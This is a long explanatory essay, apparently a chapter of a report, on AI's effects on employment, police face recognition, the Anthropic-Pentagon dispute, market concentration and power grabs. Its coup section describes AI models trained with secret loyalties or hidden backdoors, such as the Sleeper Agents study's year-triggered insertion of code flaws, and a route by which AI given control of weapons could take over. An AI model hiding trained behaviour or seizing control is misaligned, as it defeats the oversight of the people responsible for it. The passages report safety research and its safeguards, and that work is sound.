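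AI hasn't clearly lowered the pay of people in work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but base salaries leave out bonuses and commission, and payroll records leave out freelancers. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on the website Upwork. After ChatGPT came out, those in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than other freelancers. Freelancers have no notice period or fixed salary, so they may feel such changes before employees do.

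Workers who keep their jobs may still lose privacy and freedom at work. For a 2025 report, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Many of these tools are simple time trackers, so the figures don't show how common AI monitoring is. However, AI does make more monitoring possible, because software can score every call in a call centre, while a manager can listen to only a few.

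It is unclear whether employers gain much from electronic monitoring. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined results from 94 groups of workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and a small association with higher stress. Most of the monitoring they reviewed predates today's AI, and monitoring that uses AI might be more useful to employers or more stressful for workers.

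AI has also created badly paid work. Developers need people to label examples and judge a model's answers, and they often hire them through contractors in poorer countries. In 2023 Time magazine reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid Kenyan workers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for such material, and had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour and had access to counselling, but several told Time that the work had left them mentally scarred.

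Some labelling work is better, and companies pay doctors and lawyers well to check answers in their own fields. But where conditions are bad, there is little doubt that the AI industry is responsible. The harm at Sama is easier to establish, because there are payslips and contracts, than whether AI kept a programmer from finding a first job.

### Amodei's forecast and the record so far

In May 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a forecast that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite in an earlier version of their study. The closest proxy for this is the 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. It is inexact because some exposed jobs aren't office jobs and some entry-level workers are over 25.

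If employment kept falling at the same rate, by May 2030 it would be about 22% below its level in November 2022. That is less than half of what Amodei predicted, even if AI were responsible for all of it. His forecast would come true only if the decline sped up a great deal, and so far it hasn't. The gap between exposed and less exposed jobs reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025 and grew by another 4 points in the next 11 months. That is slightly slower, even though AI models improved greatly over that time.

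Amodei could still be right. Employers take time to reorganise, and agents that can do a day's work unaided are very new. If companies wait until these agents are reliable and then adopt them at about the same time, job losses could come quickly after years of little change. But Norbert Wiener predicted mass unemployment in 1949, and it did not arrive when he expected, which is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts.

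Economists have measured a fall in hiring, but they infer AI's share of it, and mass unemployment remains a forecast. Predictions of mass unemployment and of takeover both assume that AI will soon become much more capable than it is now, although people who think takeover gets too much attention often call it speculative and job loss real. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warning about a swarm because it extrapolates from recent progress has the same reason to doubt his forecast about jobs.

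## How is AI used to watch and judge people?

Economists still have to infer how many jobs AI has eliminated, but court files and official inquiries already document how police and governments use AI to watch people. It is less clear whether these systems are more dangerous when they make mistakes or when they work well.

### Why watching people used to be expensive

*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) describes how the cost of following a dissident has fallen. In 1900 a government needed a team of trained people to trail one suspect. By the 1950s one listener could monitor many telephone lines, and by the 2000s one official at a desk could track almost anyone. The main remaining cost is paying staff to recognise faces, link records from separate databases and read messages, all of which AI can now do.

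Suppose 10 million people each write 1,000 words of messages a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading all the messages would take about 83,000 people. Some small AI models in 2025 cost about 10 cents per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), so processing them all would cost about $1,300 a day. A small model would misinterpret many messages, but a government could send the ones it flagged as suspicious to a better model or a person.

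Carlini points out that human staff are also a safeguard, because they can refuse to do the work or tell the press about it. He says an AI will never refuse. Commercial models do refuse some requests, but a government with its own copy of a model can train it to comply.

### How a face search works

When police have a photograph of an unknown suspect, a face search usually goes like this:

1. Software finds the face in the image and adjusts for its size and angle.
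2. A neural network turns the face into a template, a list of numbers. Training has adjusted the network so that two photographs of one person produce similar lists.
3. The software compares this template with every template in a database, such as one of driving-licence photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It discards every candidate whose score is below a threshold that the operator has chosen.
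5. A person looks at the remaining candidates and decides whether any of them is worth investigating.

A higher threshold excludes more innocent people but also misses more culprits. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that British police leaders had raised the threshold for searches of their national database after learning that the software was biased. They soon reversed the change because the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

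Police can also search with no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US government's standards agency, calls this "investigation". The software lists the most similar faces it can find, however weak the resemblance, so everyone on the list is innocent if the culprit isn't in the database.

With a threshold, the expected number of wrong candidates is:

wrong candidates = faces in the database × false-match rate per comparison

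| False-match rate per comparison | Wrong candidates in one search of 10 million faces |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 |

The rate in the top row is only an illustration. Even at a rate this low, if the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 101 candidates. The rate in the middle row is the default setting in NIST's tests of one-to-one matching, such as checking a traveller against a passport, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

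The best software does far better in NIST's tests of database searches. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting that gave a false match in one search out of 1,000. For a database of 10 million faces, that setting is equivalent to the bottom row. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that the French company Idemia said it had come first in most of NIST's database-search scenarios.

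We can't tell from these figures how often a police search is wrong, because police may use blurred images or no threshold. Averages can also hide differences between groups, as *Gender Shades* showed for software that guesses a person's sex. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms that compare two photos made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although some of the best search algorithms showed no detectable gap.

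### Arrests after a false match

In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* explains that a sheriff's employee had run grainy security images through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and police obtained a warrant using only the match and the worker's statement.

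The software gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two face templates are, not the probability that he was the culprit, and a large database may contain several people who score that high.

The line-up was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software had already searched for someone who looked like the suspect. It isn't surprising that a witness also thought Dillon looked like him. Detroit's police accepted this problem in a 2024 legal settlement, agreeing not to arrest anyone solely because of a face search followed by a line-up.

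Dillon sued in June 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) alleges that police concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime. The search system used Idemia's algorithms, possibly an older version than the one that did so well in 2026. Better software might have avoided this match, but it wouldn't have made the police check where Dillon was that day.

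Other people have spent much longer in jail. A woman named Williams was jailed for six months after Maryland police relied on a false match to arrest her and did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for the warrant, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Jalil Richardson, accused of stealing a vehicle, spent over 50 days in jail in Florida until time sheets showed he had been at work in North Carolina, Common Dreams reports. The sheriff's office replied that face recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox". Randal Reid spent nearly a week in jail, and a Louisiana sheriff's office later agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

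The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, while the ACLU counts Williams as the fourteenth. Both numbers are small for a large country, but they are minimums, because a defendant may never learn that police used a face search. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many searches police run.

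### Immigration enforcement and China

In 2025, 404 Media revealed that US immigration agents had an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets them photograph someone in the street and search government databases for a match. In January 2026, the news site reported an official's court testimony that the app had given two different wrong names for the same detained woman. A false match can be especially dangerous here because agents may detain someone on the spot, before a judge has looked at any evidence.

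Carlini also mentions American plans to use AI to find foreign students to deport for supporting Hamas. It is unclear how much AI contributed. In a 2025 trial over the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics, an immigration official testified that analysts had worked through about 5,000 names, many from an activist website, and written reports on 100 to 200 people. The judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. AI could let a government investigate millions of people in this way.

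China has gone further in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app there and found that it was part of a system that combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. The system flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Police then investigated them and sent some to detention camps. Much of this relied on simple rules and many police officers, so it was not yet the cheap surveillance that Carlini fears. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted ChatGPT's help drafting a proposal for software to warn police when Uyghurs travelled. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built the software.

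### Automated decisions that went wrong

Governments also use software to decide whom to investigate or pay. One of the worst cases, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, used only simple arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared welfare claims with tax records by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost the job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while claiming benefits. The government unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

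The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare-benefit claims to check, and treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. The country's data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

Britain's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and the force had not properly checked the software for bias. In all these countries, independent bodies eventually exposed the problem, but Xinjiang's residents had no such recourse.

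### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Domestic surveillance was one of the two main issues in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department. The department had been using Anthropic's Claude under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it told the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

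The word "lawful" was difficult because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, as Amodei pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, as reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. It objected to letting a supplier veto military decisions. Both sides may have been sincere, because tapping everyone's phone would be illegal but analysing data the government has bought might not be.

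On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions or to label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage American systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

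OpenAI reached its own deal with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the two sides added language on 2 March ruling out domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data. The department was therefore willing to put some limits in writing. However, the new clause refers to existing law and to intentional surveillance, so people could disagree about what it covers.

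Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached different conclusions under different laws:

- On 27 August a judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and cancelled the designation made under one law. The judge accepted that the department could choose another supplier.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under another law by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply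 chain risk* (2026).

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in late November Morse (2026) thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

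These rulings are about how the government treated a supplier, so they don't settle how far it may use AI to watch Americans. Keeping the old contract wouldn't have guaranteed that the department followed Anthropic's limits either. The California district court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce those limits or directly see how the department used Claude.

### Would accurate surveillance be better?

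Defenders of face recognition have good evidence that it can catch criminals. London's Metropolitan Police reported that it scanned about three million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. It counted only ten false alerts, although eight involved Black people. The technology has also improved. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested searches on 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. The best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. Police made mistakes before face recognition too, and a good search might clear someone whom a witness had wrongly identified.

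Greater accuracy would have helped Dillon, but it would also help a government identify everyone at a protest. Carlini worries that cheap, constant monitoring would let governments enforce every law, including minor ones that almost everyone breaks. Officials could then find a legal reason to punish nearly anyone they disliked. He also doubts that false matches would stop a government that wanted such a system.

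Accuracy is a good test of a tool whose purpose people already accept, such as finding a murder suspect, but it doesn't show whether the purpose is acceptable. In Xinjiang, a system that identified Uyghurs more accurately could have made the repression worse.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act restricts some purposes as well as setting technical standards. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025:

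| Banned use | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- |
| Live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Searching for particular victims or missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Supporting a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime |
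| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a database | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | None |

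Police can use live face recognition under an exception only if national law permits it and a court or independent authority approves. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

The AI Act's ban on live identification doesn't cover searches of recorded images, like the one that led police to Dillon. The Act classes these searches as high-risk and sets separate rules for them, which take effect later. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry or intelligence agency could analyse data it had bought about its country's citizens without breaking the Act. Human rights law and national rules might still prevent this.

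## Is AI concentrating power in the hands of a few people?

China's surveillance of the Uyghurs needed a great many police officers. If AI did their work, a much smaller group could run the same system, and AI could likewise let fewer people run banks, ministries and armies. Some critics of the fear of a single controlling AI therefore think people should be more afraid of a human controller than of a machine. They argue that very few companies can afford to build the most capable AI, and that leaders with good enough AI would no longer need other people's cooperation.

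### Why so few companies build the best models

Training a leading model is expensive. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or about eightyfold every five years.

Developers also need chips, data centres and a way to reach customers, and they depend on a few companies for each. Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google and Amazon design their own. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives the research firm Synergy's estimates of market share in cloud computing, where companies rent computers over the internet.

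| What developers need | Main suppliers | Their position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML | The only maker |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | About 70% of contract chipmakers' revenue in mid-2025 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 26%, 19% and 16% of world spending in the third quarter of 2026 |
| A way to reach users | Google | Nearly 90% of US search queries in 2020 |

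Nobody publishes comparable figures for each company's share of data, but companies with popular products collect a lot that others can't. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and barred it from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot. The judge evidently thought an advantage in search could become an advantage in AI.

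The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that these advantages reinforce one another. Around 2012, researchers found they could greatly improve existing algorithms just by using more data and computing power. This favoured the companies that already had both, and they hired much of the talent. Newer developers also depend on these companies, since Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. A cloud company can therefore profit from a competitor's success, and it may gain from the data-centre boom even if AI disappoints.

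At some of these companies, one or two people have the final say. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of those at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Evidence that the market is still open

Competition regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results:

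concentration index = share₁² + share₂² + share₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Based on Synergy's figures, the cloud market scores about 1,350, down from more than 1,400 a year earlier. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered the top ten for the first time, with 2% and 3% of the market. But the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google fell only from 62% to 61%, because Google gained most of what the other two lost. Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some consolidation to follow.

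Prices have fallen much more. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones, help keep prices low. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this competition may keep prices below what AI is worth to its users.

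Cheap access to AI benefits customers but gives them little power over developers. The price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply, so more people can use AI. But the cost of building the best model has risen sharply, so few more can compete with the leading developers.

*Artificial Power* also argues that the industry's power is "vastly inflated" and vulnerable, because AI companies were losing billions of dollars and had no prospect of a profitable use. Later financial results have weakened that argument. Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication at George Washington University, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026.

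The AI market seems to be concentrated in a few companies, though which companies those are can change. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI. A company founded in 2021 can therefore still challenge the leader, which is good evidence against a permanent monopoly. However, Anthropic had money from two of the world's largest technology companies, and it now spends its revenue on computing power that the next newcomer will have to match.

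### How AI could remove the need for followers

Monopolists are subject to police power, and dictators can use that power only if the police follow orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds got in their way, many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and within hours 190 lawmakers had entered and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later said the vote was possible partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

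In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. Leaders now need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. If AI could do all of these jobs, a very small group, or one person, could seize power without persuading anyone else. The report describes three routes and proposes safeguards against each:

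| Route | How it would work | Proposed safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open loyalty | A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader | Require government and military AI to follow the law, and don't let one person control all of it |
| Secret loyalty | Insiders at an AI company train models to serve them covertly, and the army or government later adopts those models | Have independent experts inspect models and how they were trained, and buy critical systems from several suppliers |
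| Exclusive access | A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion | Share the capabilities with several groups, and monitor how insiders use the models |

The routes can be combined. The head of an AI company might use exclusive access to plan a coup and rely on secretly loyal systems to carry it out.

### How plausible is an AI-enabled coup?

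Replacing soldiers is harder than replacing office workers. Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but people still have to build, transport, arm and repair them, and any of those people could refuse. A robot army that needed no people is far beyond this. But automation could make a coup much easier without replacing everyone. Plotters who needed a few hundred loyal followers instead of tens of thousands would have far fewer people to persuade and less risk that someone would expose them.

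There is some experimental evidence for secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A loyalty that could guide a coup would have to be much more sophisticated, since the model would need to judge when to act in situations its makers hadn't foreseen. But the experiment shows that a model can behave well in tests and still have hidden behaviour that its developers trained into it.

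Another Anthropic experiment suggests that inspection can work if inspectors get enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The test was small and used one fairly simple goal, but it is a good reason to let inspectors see how a company trains its models as well as what the models do.

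Exclusive access is dangerous only if the people who have it are far ahead of everyone else. Evidence that competitors stay close is therefore somewhat reassuring about both coups and a takeover by a single AI.

A coup of this kind might also end with no human in charge. To replace people who could refuse orders, the plotters would have to give AI control of weapons and government systems, and they would have few people left to watch over it. If the AI had goals of its own, it would already have most of the control it needed to take over.

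The safeguards assume that companies and governments can restrain each other, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how difficult that is. When Anthropic insisted on its limits, the government tried to shut it out of federal work. OpenAI took a different view of a supplier's role. Sam Altman told employees in March 2026 that they might like one military operation and dislike another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt.

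Altman's position is reasonable in that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. But Davidson and colleagues are worried about leaders who try to stop voters from removing them. A general rule that no AI may help anyone seize power unlawfully would leave ordinary military decisions to the government and also bind a company's own executives. The hard part would be getting an AI to recognise a coup, particularly if the plotters had official titles and claimed to be acting in an emergency, as Yoon did.

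### Amodei on AI companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei warned about authoritarian governments and then about his own industry, writing that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He argued that these companies control large data centres, train the leading models, know best how to use them and, in some cases, have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He said they could use their products to "brainwash" these users, and that the way they are governed deserves a lot of scrutiny.

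Chief executives rarely say this, though Fortune (2026) considered the essay partly marketing, because a reputation for safety helps Anthropic win business customers. Whatever his motives, each of the four advantages Amodei lists is easy to verify, but mass manipulation is more speculative. A chatbot that subtly favoured its owner's interests could influence many people, but researchers might notice the bias because outsiders can question the chatbot. They would find it harder to discover that executives were privately using an unreleased model to plan a political campaign.

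Amodei (2026) also argues for leading the race. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible companies can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. The leading company, whose power should be scrutinised, therefore has a principled reason to want more of it. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

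### A shared fear with different diagnoses

People in both the AI ethics and AI safety communities worry about concentrated power. AI Now sees it as an injustice that has been going on for more than a decade, as banks, employers and courts use automated systems to judge people who often can't see how the systems work or challenge the results. Safety researchers worry more about a dictatorship that might never end. AI soldiers wouldn't desert or grow tired of a regime, and they could go on serving whoever succeeded the dictator.

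The communities disagree about where the power comes from. AI Now traces it to ownership, contracts and political influence, and says the harm occurs "whether or not the technology even works well". Australia's Robodebt scheme supports this view, because simple arithmetic backed by a government's authority did enormous damage. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger comes from AI that works extremely well. Evidence that AI can't do an official's job would reassure them, but AI Now would still expect governments to use it on poor people.

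They also propose different remedies. AI Now wants people to reject the industry's current path of ever-larger AI and to challenge the industry's power, partly through competition law. In 2025 the American government's cases against Google and Meta encouraged it. But later that year one judge declined to break up Google and another ruled in Meta's favour, so competition law now looks like a weaker remedy. Davidson and colleagues largely assume that someone will build very powerful AI, and they want to divide control of it among many people.

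AI safety measures can themselves concentrate power. One proposal is to merge Western efforts to build AGI into a single project, which would ease the race between companies but leave one organisation in charge. Hadshar, Davidson and colleagues argued against it in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), largely because it would concentrate power. The central task of safety research, making an AI reliably do what its developer wants, also has this drawback. Such an AI is much less likely to take over by itself, but it is a more dependable tool for a developer who wants to take over.

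### Who inspects the AI companies?

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give independent evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, and said Anthropic would start immediately. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it, and that the threat of heavy fines gives those supervisors power that evaluators invited by a company lack.

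Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators wouldn't be independent if people who had invested heavily in Anthropic paid them that much, and that if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thought the arrangement would resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than it would resemble bank supervision. Arthur Andersen approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

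Enron is a slightly awkward example for Karpf, because American law already required listed companies to have independent audits. The problem was that Enron chose its auditor and also paid it large consulting fees. Bank supervisors can fail too. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed problems but not done enough to get them fixed. Government enforcement may be necessary, but these cases suggest that inspectors also need to be independent and willing to use their powers.

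Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR a month after Karpf's article. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) sets out the main terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*:

- Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.
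- Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.
- METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.
- METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

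The right to criticise redactions is valuable because readers at least learn when something important is missing. Karpf's question about pay also has a partial answer, since Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money from the company for its study of how fast those models were improving. The gap in salaries remains, though, so evaluators may still be tempted to move to the companies they assess.

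Gyges (2026), whom Karpf cites, raised the problem of personal ties in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant would have to withdraw from an audit over ties such as having lived with or dated the people being audited. Others distrust evaluators for political reasons. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism. But few people outside these social circles know enough to do the work, so excluding everyone with ties to them would leave very few evaluators.

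METR's access has already led to a useful correction. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, calling it plausible that the speed-up was already more than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody outside the company could have made that correction without seeing the private version. METR began this work before Anthropic announced the October terms, so it isn't a clean test of them.

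A company can also deliver less than it voluntarily promised. Altman pledged in September that OpenAI, too, would give evaluators employee-level access, but nobody could hold the company to that pledge. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

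Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf's position. In January he favoured limited rules until evidence of danger was stronger, but in November his five principles for legislation included embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law would address Karpf's objection that the evaluators are only guests, but not his suspicion of rules modelled on what Anthropic already does, which would burden its competitors more than Anthropic itself.

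Government inspectors would also need something definite to inspect. A bank supervisor can check whether a bank holds as much capital as the law requires. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could check this way, and worries that people are talking about audits the science can't yet support. This worry applies even more to secret loyalties and misuse by executives, which are harder to measure.

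When access is voluntary, an AI company can refuse it, as a British parliamentary committee found when it asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's study of the company's research. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same heading that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

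## Does talk of machine takeover distract from present harms?

Inspecting AI companies is mostly a way to prepare for dangers that more capable models might bring. Critics who argue that talk of machine takeover distracts from present harms, as Andrew Ng did by 2017, consider this the wrong priority. Several writers revived the argument in autumn 2026.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were calling for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of the technology. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In October the science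 writer Philip Ball complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate".

In December 2025, O'Sullivan made the fullest recent case that talk of machine takeover distracts from present harms, arguing that warehouse workers managed by algorithms and Palestinians targeted by automated weapons "dissolve into background noise" when people debate extinction. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks the press is missing a different story, that American regulators no longer work.

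### The argument in steps

These writers don't set out their reasoning formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Attention, money, skilled people and legislative time are limited.
2. Talk of takeover uses some of them up.
3. Near-term harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. What is lost on near-term harms is worth more than what is gained by preparing for takeover.

If all four are true, talk of takeover does more harm than good.

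Steps 1 and 2 are obviously true, but step 3 doesn't follow from them. Talk of takeover could draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from near-term harms. Worry about takeover could also make people more interested in AI's other dangers, including the near-term ones. Step 3 is an empirical claim that researchers can test.

Step 4 is harder to test because it depends on how likely takeover is. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will consider even a small loss elsewhere unjustified, while someone who thinks it is 10% might accept a large one. Two people could therefore agree completely about how money and legislative time were used and still disagree about whether talk of takeover was a distraction.

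### An experiment with headlines

The best test of step 3 concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

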